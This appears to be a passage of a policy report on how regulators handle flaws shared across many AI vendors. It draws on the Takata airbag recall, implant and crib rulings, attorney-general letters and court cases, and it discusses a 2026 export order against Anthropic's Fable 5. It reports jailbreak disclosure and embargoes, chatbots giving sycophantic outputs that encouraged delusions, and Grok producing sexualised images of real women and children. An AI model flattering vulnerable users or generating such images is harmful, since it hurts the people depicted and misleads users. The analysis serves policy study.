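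AI companies have an easier task in one respect, because a vendor that runs its own model can deploy a fix within minutes, without asking customers to install anything or showing outsiders what has changed. In the embargo example, the eight fast vendors could deploy their fixes in week 13 without announcing them. If attackers already knew of the flaw, only the two slow vendors' customers would be exposed during the rest of the embargo, which would reduce the exposure from 130 vendor-weeks to 26. Deploying the fixes silently is no worse than publishing in week 13, and it is much better if attackers did not know of the flaw. So an embargo on an AI flaw should cover only what people say about the technique, and each vendor should deploy its fix as soon as it is ready. The main exception is open-weight models.

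A leaked jailbreak would do more damage than a leaked processor flaw. Someone who reads about a processor flaw still needs considerable skill to turn it into an attack, while a jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chat window. This danger also makes it harder for the coordinator to pressure slow vendors. Project Zero could credibly threaten to publish on a fixed date, and the processor makers worked to that date. A clearing house could hardly publish a working prompt for biological weapons because one company had missed a deadline. It could embarrass the company by reporting that its model still failed the test, without revealing the prompt. But a vendor that did not mind the embarrassment could leave the flaw open until someone with legal power told it to act.

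## Orders and deadlines that covered a whole industry

Regulators sometimes give every company whose products share a defect a legal deadline for fixing it. The largest example is the US recall of Takata airbags, which shows that a single order covering many companies can speed up repairs even when most of them miss its deadlines. Other authorities have acted against the worst product first, or banned a whole design after years of separate recalls. With AI, regulators have mostly sent letters and obtained promises from companies.

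### One airbag part in twelve companies' cars

The Japanese company Takata sold carmakers airbag inflators, metal canisters in which a chemical burns to fill the bag with gas. After years of heat and humidity, the chemical can burn too fast, bursting the canister and throwing metal fragments at the people in the car. Cars from different makers shared this flaw because the makers had all bought the same kind of part.

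For years, automakers recalled Takata's airbag inflators piecemeal, each time covering only the cars that the current theory of the defect explained. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015), Honda began in November 2008, when Takata blamed a machine at a plant in Washington state. A later theory involved damp conditions at a plant in Mexico. Then inflators ruptured in Florida and Puerto Rico in cars that no recall had covered. In November 2014, NHTSA demanded that Takata report a defect in its driver's-side inflators, but Takata refused and did not admit one until May 2015. In the meantime, the agency fined it $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate with the investigation, Fortune (2015) reported.

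By autumn 2015, twelve carmakers had to replace about 23 million inflators in 19 million vehicles. On its own, Takata would have needed at least 27 months to make the replacements, even if it had sent every one to the United States. The carmakers also needed parts from Takata's competitors, and someone had to decide whose cars would get them first.

On 3 November NHTSA ordered all twelve carmakers to speed up their repairs. According to Carrier Management (2015), it had never used its power to make an industry do this. NHTSA had spent five months preparing, whereas the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 about a day after hearing of the jailbreak. In that time NHTSA questioned Takata, rival suppliers and the carmakers, published their answers, and brought the carmakers together to agree on what made an inflator dangerous. Each carmaker then ranked its own cars, and NHTSA checked the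 rankings.

The main risk factors were the inflator's age, time spent in a hot and humid region, and its position in the car. Ruptures on the driver's side were the deadliest, killing about one in ten of the drivers involved. The order used these factors to divide the cars into groups:

| Group | Cars included, broadly | Parts available by | Target for finishing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model year 2008 or older, from humid regions, with a recalled driver's inflator | 31 March 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
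| 2 | Other cars with a recalled driver's inflator, and cars from humid regions with the more failure-prone passenger inflators | 30 September 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 3 | Remaining cars, mostly newer ones with only a passenger inflator to replace | 31 December 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 4 | Cars that had received a temporary replacement | None set | 31 December 2019 |

NHTSA ranked cars rather than companies, so a single carmaker could have old cars from Florida in the first group and newer ones from Minnesota in the third. All twelve carmakers faced the same standard, but the amount of urgent work each had depended on how dangerous its cars were. A regulator could similarly give the shortest deadline to AI models that combine strong capabilities with weak safeguards.

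The agency did this without knowing exactly why the inflators ruptured. Several groups of engineers had looked for the root cause and found only patterns, but these were enough to rank the cars by risk. Some carmakers installed new inflators of the recalled design as a stopgap, because these would be safe for some years. A new classifier for a known jailbreak is a similar stopgap.

### What happened to the deadlines

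The carmakers fell far behind. In November 2017, Krisher's *Report Shows Takata Recall Still Moving Slowly* said they had replaced 43% of the inflators recalled so far and were only about halfway to the year-end goal for the older, more dangerous ones. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Wants Carmakers to Make Takata Recall Plans Public*, 19.4 million inflators were due to be replaced by that deadline. About 6.2 million were still in cars the following June.

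Companies under the same order performed very differently:

| Carmaker | Inflators replaced, late 2017 | Repairs completed, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | 64.8% | 88.8% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2.3% | 40.1% |
| All carmakers tracked | 43% | 76.3% |

The 2020 figures come from the Daily Herald's *Mercedes has worst Takata air bag recall completion rate*. The recall already covered 19 carmakers in 2017. Between 2017 and 2020 it grew from about 43 million inflators to 56 million, so companies had to repair more cars just to keep their completion rates steady.

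Honda had the most inflators to replace, over 17 million, and still had the highest completion rate in 2020. Mercedes blamed its slow progress on a later start and on its decision to replace the whole airbag module, which required parts from several suppliers. But Jaguar Land Rover, Volkswagen and Ferrari also started in 2016, and all were well past 60% completion. Unwilling owners probably don't explain Mercedes's slow progress either. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) compares recalls from 2010 to 2022 at their fifth quarterly report, and Mercedes had completed 70.2% of its other recalls by that stage but only 12.2% of its Takata recalls. A common order makes such comparisons possible, so a slow company can no longer blame difficulties that its rivals have overcome.

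The penalties for lateness were uneven. Takata agreed to pay $70 million, and another $130 million if it broke its settlement or the law. Carmakers had "target" completion dates with no set fine, although NHTSA could take a company to court for breaching the order. NHTSA also repeatedly granted extensions. A 2017 report by the programme's independent monitor, which NHTSA published, lists schedule changes for BMW, General Motors, Daimler Vans, Ford, Nissan, Mercedes and Mazda, mostly because of problems with replacement parts. Beene reported that when the twelve original carmakers missed the 2017 deadline, the agency wrote to them in May 2018 asking for meetings and new timetables.

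Flexibility was reasonable while parts were scarce, since fines would not have fixed the inflator shortage. It was harder to justify once supplies improved. A better order might have suspended penalties only for companies that could prove a shortage, and fined the others for each month of delay.

NHTSA also strengthened the programme in December 2016 by adding milestones for later groups of cars. Carmakers had to repair 15% of a group by the end of the first quarter after repairs began and 40% by the end of the second, rising to 100% after ten quarters. They also had to certify that they had enough parts, or apply for an extension 45 days before the supply deadline. These interim targets let officials spot a slow company years before the final date.

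In 2018 NHTSA got the carmakers to publish their repair plans. It reported that the number of unrepaired vehicles in the three most urgent groups fell by half that year. Publicity was only one possible cause, because state motor vehicle departments had also begun writing to owners, and some companies were sending people to owners' homes. Ford had told owners of certain 2006 Ranger pickups not to drive them, and the share of those pickups repaired rose from 6% to 82% in ten months.

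By December 2020 the carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for 79% of the inflators in the first ten groups. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) found that completion rates after 18 months were at least twice those in other recalls of similarly old cars. John Buretta, the monitor, was assessing a programme he had helped to run, and news of the deaths probably brought in owners who would have ignored an ordinary recall. Still, recalls of old cars usually reach only around 60% completion, so the order and the work that followed it very likely helped.

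The slow repairs led to more deaths. NHTSA had confirmed seven US deaths when it issued the order. By February 2026 it had confirmed 28, according to NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles*, and about 225,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles still needed repairs.

### Counting what is finished

A deadline is useful only if someone can tell who has met it. Airbag repairs were easy to verify because a mechanic had either replaced the inflator or not. Calculating the share of cars repaired was harder, because carmakers could leave out cars that had probably gone off the road. The amended order allowed this only if a car was at least five years old and had been unregistered for three years, and an outside data source supported the conclusion that it was no longer in use. Without these conditions, a company could have raised the share of cars it had repaired by claiming that the ones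 it couldn't find had been scrapped.

Regulators relied heavily on the carmakers' own figures for recall repairs. A 2018 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that NHTSA had the authority to verify completion rates but did not do so, according to a summary in Safe Home Alabama's *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*. In its 2025 report, NHTSA wrote that it still could not verify the number of repairs with the limited data it received.

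AI regulators can easily count the leading models and test them without the vendors' figures, but an order would first have to state how low a model's error rate must be for the flaw to count as repaired.

Vendors of hosted models also need neither spare parts nor their customers' cooperation, so they avoid the two worst causes of delay in the Takata recall. Buretta's team had to knock on doors in Houston, where 85% of the owners it spoke to booked a repair. Vendors of open-weight models would be worse off than Honda, because they often cannot find the people who hold copies.

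When a repair is delayed, fewer owners tend to get it. In NHTSA's 2025 analysis of vehicle recalls, completion rates were roughly 80% when a repair was available within 60 days and roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year. Older cars may account for part of that difference, but delay was also an important predictor in NHTSA's statistical model. This is a reason to release fixes early when customers must install them themselves, as with software built on an open-weight model.

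### Breast implants: one brand or a whole class

In 2019, US and French regulators reached different conclusions about textured breast implants, which can cause a rare cancer of the immune system called BIA-ALCL. Several manufacturers sold these implants, but most of the known cases involved one brand, Allergan's Biocell.

On 24 July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Allergan to recall Biocell products. The agency had counted 573 cases worldwide, including 33 deaths. Allergan had made the implants in 481 of the cases, and in 12 of the 13 deaths for which the agency knew the manufacturer. A popular brand will have more cases even if it is no more dangerous, so the FDA also compared rates. It estimated that the risk with Biocell was about six times that with other textured implants sold in the United States. Allergan agreed to a worldwide recall.

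The FDA left the other brands on sale. It had concluded in May that textured implants as a class did not meet the legal standard for a ban, and it changed its view only of Biocell after seeing the new figures.

France had already gone further in April 2019, when its medicines agency, ANSM, banned the most heavily textured implants and those coated with polyurethane. The ban covered products from six manufacturers. ANSM knew of 59 cases in France. It reasoned that the risk rose with the roughness of the surface, and it acted as a precaution while acknowledging that the danger was rare. Smooth and lightly textured implants remained available. Neither regulator advised women without symptoms to have their implants removed.

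Suppose equal numbers of women would choose Biocell and rival textured implants, leading to six future cases with Biocell and one with the rivals. If regulators remove only Biocell and its customers switch to the rivals, the total falls from seven to two. Banning both would prevent those two cases as well, provided the women switched to smooth implants. Removing Biocell alone therefore gives most of the benefit, and whether to ban the rest depends on what patients would lose.

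They would have lost relatively little from the French precaution, because smooth implants were a ready substitute for most purposes. The FDA, however, had a measured difference between the product it singled out and its rivals. The officials who acted against Fable 5 never published a comparable measurement. If a regulator could show that one AI model, even with its safeguards, gave users six times as much dangerous help as any rival, few people would object to the regulator starting with that model.

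### From crib recalls to a ban on the design

A drop-side crib has a side that slides down so a parent can reach the baby more easily. When the hardware broke or someone assembled the crib wrongly, the side could come partly loose, leaving a gap in which a baby could suffocate. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) linked the design to at least 32 infant deaths from 2000 onwards.

For years the commission and manufacturers dealt with this by recalling particular models, millions of cribs in all, while other companies went on selling cribs with moving sides. In 2008 Congress told the commission to write stronger mandatory crib standards. The commission approved them in December 2010, and from 28 June 2011 nobody could make or sell a crib that failed to meet them, which ended the traditional drop-side design. Child-care centres and hotels had until 28 December 2012 to replace theirs.

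The rule worked as a common deadline because shops could tell whether a crib complied and could not legally sell one that didn't. Manufacturers could also switch to a safe alternative, cribs with fixed sides, but AI vendors have no such alternative. The years of recalls are still a warning against dealing with a shared flaw one company at a time. Repeated reports about different brands probably mean that the design itself is at fault.

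### The attorneys general write to the AI industry

US state attorneys general can sue companies under consumer-protection laws, and in 2025 they began addressing AI companies as a group. In August, 44 of them wrote to leading AI companies after reports of chatbots having sexualised conversations with children. They warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would be held accountable, but did not set out a detailed plan for fixing the chatbots.

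A second letter, in December 2025, was closer to a common order. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and several makers of companion chatbots. They were concerned about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", in which a chatbot flatters users or encourages false beliefs, and they connected such outputs to suicides and other violence. They asked each company to commit to safeguards by 16 January 2026. These included:

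- safety tests before release
- audits by outsiders who could publish their findings without the company's approval
- procedures for recalling a model
- clear warnings, and direct notice to users who had received harmful outputs

The attorneys general gave the companies named in the letter a deadline, but a company could meet it by promising to act. They set no limit on how often a model could flatter a delusional user, and they did not rank the companies by risk, though a companion app that encourages emotional attachment probably needs faster attention than a general assistant on a phone. The penalty was also uncertain, since each state would have to bring its own case and prove that the company had broken an existing law.

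Little is publicly known about how the companies responded, which is a weakness. NHTSA posted carmakers' recall completion rates, so reporters could see that Mercedes was last. The attorneys general created no comparable public record, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 13 companies made or kept the commitments.

### Grok and the other image generators

Shortly before the January deadline, regulators turned to a single product, Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

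Governments acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), to stop. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote only to xAI. The company first limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

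Other tools besides Grok could make such pictures. The magazine *Wired* had reported in December that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini images, and specialised "nudify" apps had existed for years. But Grok was built into a large social network, where anyone could request an image under a woman's own post and everyone could see the result. This made the harm faster and more public. Regulators had a good reason to start with Grok, much as the FDA did with Biocell, although they had image counts for Grok and no comparable measurements for its rivals.

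Rules covering the other products arrived separately and more slowly. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, and ministers promised to ban nudification tools. European lawmakers took up a similar ban in their revision of the AI Act.

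The American removal duty applies to platforms that host images, so it does not require vendors to improve their models' safeguards. The British offence covers users of any tool, but police have to find them. A ban on tools comes closest to a rule on the shared flaw, but it raises the question of how to treat a general image editor that produces such images only when a user gets past its filters. Grok's developer had to change its product within weeks, while its competitors faced no common test of whether their products would also produce such images.

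### The dates in the White House accord

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six large AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

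The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. It might still worry about how officials would react, given the June order against Anthropic, but unlike Takata, it cannot know the penalty in advance. Companies outside the accord have no deadline to meet, even if their models share a flaw with those of the six companies in it.

Outsiders will be able to check fairly easily whether each company has hired an auditor. A safety team will be harder to judge, because a company could give existing staff a new title. Neither deadline requires a vendor to fix a particular jailbreak, and all six companies have the same deadlines regardless of how capable or well protected their models are. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so auditors who start on time will at first have no common standard to apply.

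## Competition and the law on singling out one firm

An order that stops one vendor's product can send customers to rivals whose products have the same flaw. The available figures make it hard to tell how much business moved in June 2026. American and British courts have usually let regulators start with one firm, provided they have a reason.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Nobody has published a sound measurement of how the suspension affected the market. The available figures are mostly monthly, cover only part of the market, and don't separate the effects of the suspension from those of other events.

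Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI vendor. In April, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts Anthropic at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Anthropic gained about eight points between April and June, despite the suspension. But the index still counts a company as an Anthropic customer if it lost Fable 5 and kept paying for Opus 4.8, or if it moved most of its work to OpenAI and kept one Claude subscription.

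Spending data would show that kind of move. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on the company's card transactions, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI was ahead in June, when Fable 5 was offline for more than half the month. This is consistent with some customers shifting their spending, but a single month's lead on one company's cards is weak evidence. Smaller vendors do not seem to have benefited, since Anthropic and OpenAI together took about 97.5% of the spending in June and 97.8% in July.

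Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures relayed by Willison. Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, which was modest by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, attributes the slowdown to unpopular Opus models, Fable 5's data-retention terms and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. The third quarter began on the day Fable 5 came back, so the suspension could have affected that quarter's revenue only through lingering distrust.

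A rough estimate shows why the loss would be hard to see. Suppose Anthropic was earning $50 billion a year in June, or about $137 million a day, and Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that. Suppose half of that tenth went to rivals and the rest stayed with Anthropic's older models. Over 18 days Anthropic would have lost about $120 million, roughly 1% of its revenue for the quarter. The true figure could be several times larger and still be hidden by the growth of a company whose sales rise by a third in two months.

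Daily usage data are available from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach many vendors' models, but any fall in Anthropic's share there in June could be part of a longer trend. Asplund found in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models had grown from a small fraction of OpenRouter's traffic to more than half since March.

Observers also disagree about how easily customers can switch. Ramp's economist called the cost of switching between models minimal in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that called the suspended models, then check data-handling restrictions, promises to customers and validation procedures before using a substitute. Both are probably right about different customers. A programmer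 can change coding assistants in an afternoon, while a bank may need weeks to approve a new model. Few banks can have come to depend on Fable 5 in its three days on sale, though.

Investors cared more about the precedent than about the lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but cut the chance of a stock market listing by late that month from about 88% to 78% and lowered the bottom of its range for the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, and most of the pessimism faded once the controls ended. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's median date.

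According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "material revenue losses" in connection with the February dispute with the Defense Department. It also warned that measures similar to the June order could recur and cause "significant reputational harm".

### Rivals can lose trust too

An order against one firm does not always help its competitors. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced US sales of the German brands BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 cars, worth some $5.2 billion. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but more lost faith in German carmakers or in diesel. Internet searches and social media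 posts showed the same change of mood.

Toys followed a similar pattern in 2007, when American regulators announced a wave of recalls, mostly over lead in products made in China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examined Christmas sales of toys for infants and preschoolers. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% less than expected. Parents could not tell in the store which toys were safe, so they bought less from the whole category.

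Customers of AI vendors are in a similar position, because few can test a model's safeguards themselves. If they blame Anthropic for the June shutdown, OpenAI and Google gain. If they conclude that Washington can shut off any American model at short notice, every American vendor loses some foreign business, including those that received no letter. An analysis in Fortune (2026) raised this second possibility in June, well before the five senators did. The July figures from Ramp can't show whether foreign customers are leaving, since they cover American businesses.

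Regulators can limit an unearned gain for rivals by testing the rivals' models quickly. To limit the loss of trust, they have to explain publicly what was wrong with the product they stopped and which other products they have checked.

### Who reports a flaw, and who keeps quiet

If officials act only against the model named in a report, a vendor has an incentive to report a competitor's flaw, even one its own model shares, because it can win some of the competitor's customers. If officials instead test all the leading models after every report, the vendor may bring an order on itself, so companies that know of a shared flaw may say nothing.

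Amazon had mixed interests in June, but they make its report fairly credible. Fortune reported that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and that its stake accounted for more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon therefore had little reason to exaggerate the flaw. The other companies that called officials that week may have had more to gain, but the press never named them, so nobody outside the government can judge. Officials can guard against self-interested reports by reproducing the flaw before acting and recording who reported it.

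Vendors also decide how much to publish about their own models. Anthropic had advertised Mythos as exceptionally good at hacking, and officials then treated it as the bar for a national security threat. A vendor with an equally capable model and a quieter announcement might have attracted less attention. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors of this risk, saying its public positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" and enforcement that similar rivals might not face. The company still expected to keep speaking out. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how officials will behave.

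Suppose a vendor finds a flaw in its own model, and an order over the flaw would cost it 100. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that someone else will find the flaw and trigger the order, so its expected cost is 30. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that officials will issue the order, so its expected cost is 50. The vendor therefore keeps quiet. But if officials promise that a vendor that reports its own flaw and fixes it by an agreed date will bear no more than the cost of the repair, say 20, reporting becomes cheaper than keeping quiet.

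*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an enforcer can charge those who report themselves slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. Deterrence stays about the same, and the enforcer saves the effort of finding them. For a shared flaw, the promise of a lower penalty would need to cover more than the vendor's own conduct, because a vendor that reports a technique also tells officials how to test every other vendor.

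Fear of being singled out can also make companies behave better. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about sites with penalties above a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces near sites just above the cutoff with workplaces near sites just below it. After a press release, nearby sites in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

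The evidence from OSHA's press releases supports making an example of one firm better than anything from the June episode does. It also fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that software vendors patch faster when they fear disclosure or comparison with rivals. But OSHA chose sites by the size of the penalty and publicised violations of rules that already bound every site, so a factory manager who read the press release knew what to fix. An AI vendor had no such guidance after the June order, and might just have stopped describing its models as dangerous.

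### Firms that asked to wait for their competitors

American firms have twice asked the Supreme Court to delay an order until their competitors were under one too, and lost both times.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that two car parts sellers, Moog Industries and C.E. Niehoff & Co., had each charged competing customers different prices in a way that could harm competition. The Robinson-Patman Act forbids this, and the FTC ordered both companies to stop. Both argued that they would suffer serious losses if they had to stop while their competitors continued. One appeals court refused to delay Moog's order, but another put Niehoff's on hold until the FTC had acted against its competitors.

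The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958) and sided with the commission in both. It reasoned that a practice that looks common to an industry may not be, and that the commission knows better than a court whether to proceed against every firm at once or one at a time. The commission also has to decide where to use its limited staff and budget. Courts should therefore defer to the commission on timing unless it has committed a "patent abuse of discretion", and should not consider the question at all if the firm never raised it with the commission.

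*FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967) tested that exception. Universal-Rundle made plumbing fixtures and gave a discount to customers who bought a full truckload, which some smaller customers could not afford. When the commission ordered it to stop, the company produced sworn statements that its larger competitors offered truckload discounts too, but the commission refused to postpone the order. An appeals court called this refusal a patent abuse of discretion and told the commission to investigate the whole industry.

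The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. A truckload discount is illegal only if it may harm competition. Universal-Rundle had shown that its competitors gave such discounts, but not that those discounts might harm competition. The Court accepted that the commission does not have unlimited power to arbitrarily destroy one of many lawbreakers in an industry, but it did not see that happening in this case.

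A vendor in Anthropic's position would struggle to meet that standard. Evidence that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities is like evidence that other firms gave truckload discounts. Officials could answer that a model's danger depends on what else it can do and how well its other safeguards work. Losing one product for 18 days also falls far short of destroying a company.

But the FTC cases are weaker support for the government than they seem, because the Robinson-Patman Act already bound every seller and the commission was only choosing the order in which to enforce it. In June no published rule specified what AI vendors' safeguards had to withstand. The Commerce letter created a duty for one company, and its competitors broke no rule by continuing as before. The argument that a regulator has to start somewhere is much stronger when the regulator is enforcing a general rule.

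### When an agency has to explain itself

Under American administrative law, an agency must treat similar cases alike or give a legitimate reason for treating them differently. This gives a firm that is singled out less protection than a right to equal treatment would.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to renew a Florida radio station's licence because the station's owners had produced television quiz shows in which they gave contestants the answers. It renewed the licences of the network NBC, which had broadcast such shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), a federal appeals court in Washington sent the station's case back because the commission had not explained why the difference in conduct justified such different outcomes, but it did not order the commission to treat the two alike.

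Had the same rule applied in June, officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 in writing. They had several possible reasons to offer, including the greater strength of the underlying model, Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the jailbreak and suspected Chinese access. Any of these might have satisfied a court, but making officials choose one and support it with evidence would still have been valuable, because other vendors would have learned what to avoid.

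British courts take a similar approach. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's competition regulator, offered reduced penalties to companies that admitted fixing tobacco prices. The cigarette maker Gallaher, the supermarket chain Somerfield and the retailer TM Retail accepted. TM Retail had asked what would happen if another company appealed and won, and the OFT assured it that it would benefit too. Other companies then appealed and won. The OFT repaid TM Retail but refused to repay Gallaher, which had paid about £50 million, or Somerfield.

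The Supreme Court ruled for the regulator in *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), holding that English public law has no separate right to equal treatment. Inconsistency matters as evidence that a decision was irrational, and here the regulator had a rational explanation. It had made TM Retail a promise by mistake and did not have to repeat the mistake at public expense. A British vendor singled out over a shared flaw would therefore have to show that no sensible regulator could have drawn the distinction, which is difficult if the regulator has any relevant evidence about the vendor's model.

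### The legal basis of the Commerce letter

The "is informed" letter fits awkwardly with all of this, because it names one company by design. Commerce has mostly used such letters for chips. In August 2022 it sent them to Nvidia and AMD, which compete in AI chips, and in October it issued public rules for the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters often precede broader restrictions. But three days after the June order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

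The letter's legal basis was doubtful for reasons unrelated to equal treatment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

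Even if the models count as controlled technology, Commerce can restrict only their export. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to a model counts as an export, called a deemed export, only if the company *releases* the technology. A Claude user types a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which stay on the vendor's computers. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, access that is only theoretical or potential is not a release. The department has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

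Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay's author compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, but the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The author argues that slow and costly extraction from a model should be treated the same way.

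Rozenshtein considers another argument more promising for the government. The regulations define technology broadly to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking particular answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

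The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, also suggests a gap in the law. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Commerce still interpreted use of the model as an export when it relaxed the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter of 26 June, which waived the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, "including deemed exports and reexports". They would need that waiver only if using the model were otherwise an export. Under this interpretation, Commerce could impose the same requirement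 on any American vendor with foreign users or staff. But if the interpretation is wrong, the order against Anthropic was unlawful even if no other model had the flaw.

### What a court could review

These objections are hard to raise in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which firms normally use to challenge an agency's action as arbitrary. An agency's duty to explain why it treats similar firms differently comes mainly from that law, so a vendor cannot simply rely on *Melody Music*. The vendor can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court kept such challenges very narrow when no statute provides for ordinary review. The vendor would have to show something close to a violation of a specific prohibition.

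A firm singled out for enforcement could still bring a constitutional claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a wider strip of land from a homeowner than from her neighbours before connecting her to the public water supply. The Supreme Court held that even a single person can claim a violation of equal protection if officials intentionally treat her differently without any rational basis. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), however, the Court warned against extending this rule to decisions that depend on discretion. It reasoned that if everyone on a road is speeding, a police officer may stop one driver without explaining the choice. Courts would probably give a national security official at least as much leeway.

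A vendor might do better by showing that officials were punishing it for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids even when they could lawfully have acted for another reason. Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon was right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". A judge could treat that as a sign of hostility, although Hegseth did not issue the order. The government would reply that it acted on Amazon's report and would have done the same to any vendor. In the separate case over the Pentagon's designation, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel let the department exclude Claude, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

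The known court challenge to the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the export-control statute, that Congress has barred controls on "informational materials" under a related emergency law, and that the models' answers are such materials.

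Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling. Courts normally dismiss a case once the order is gone. They make an exception when an agency could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly kept open the option of reimposing the controls. But a customer who has regained access has little reason to pay for litigation. Anthropic had even less reason to sue, since it was negotiating with the same officials and, as Fortune (2026) noted, preparing to go public. A short order against a single company can therefore end before any court decides whether it was lawful.

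### The European power to recall one model

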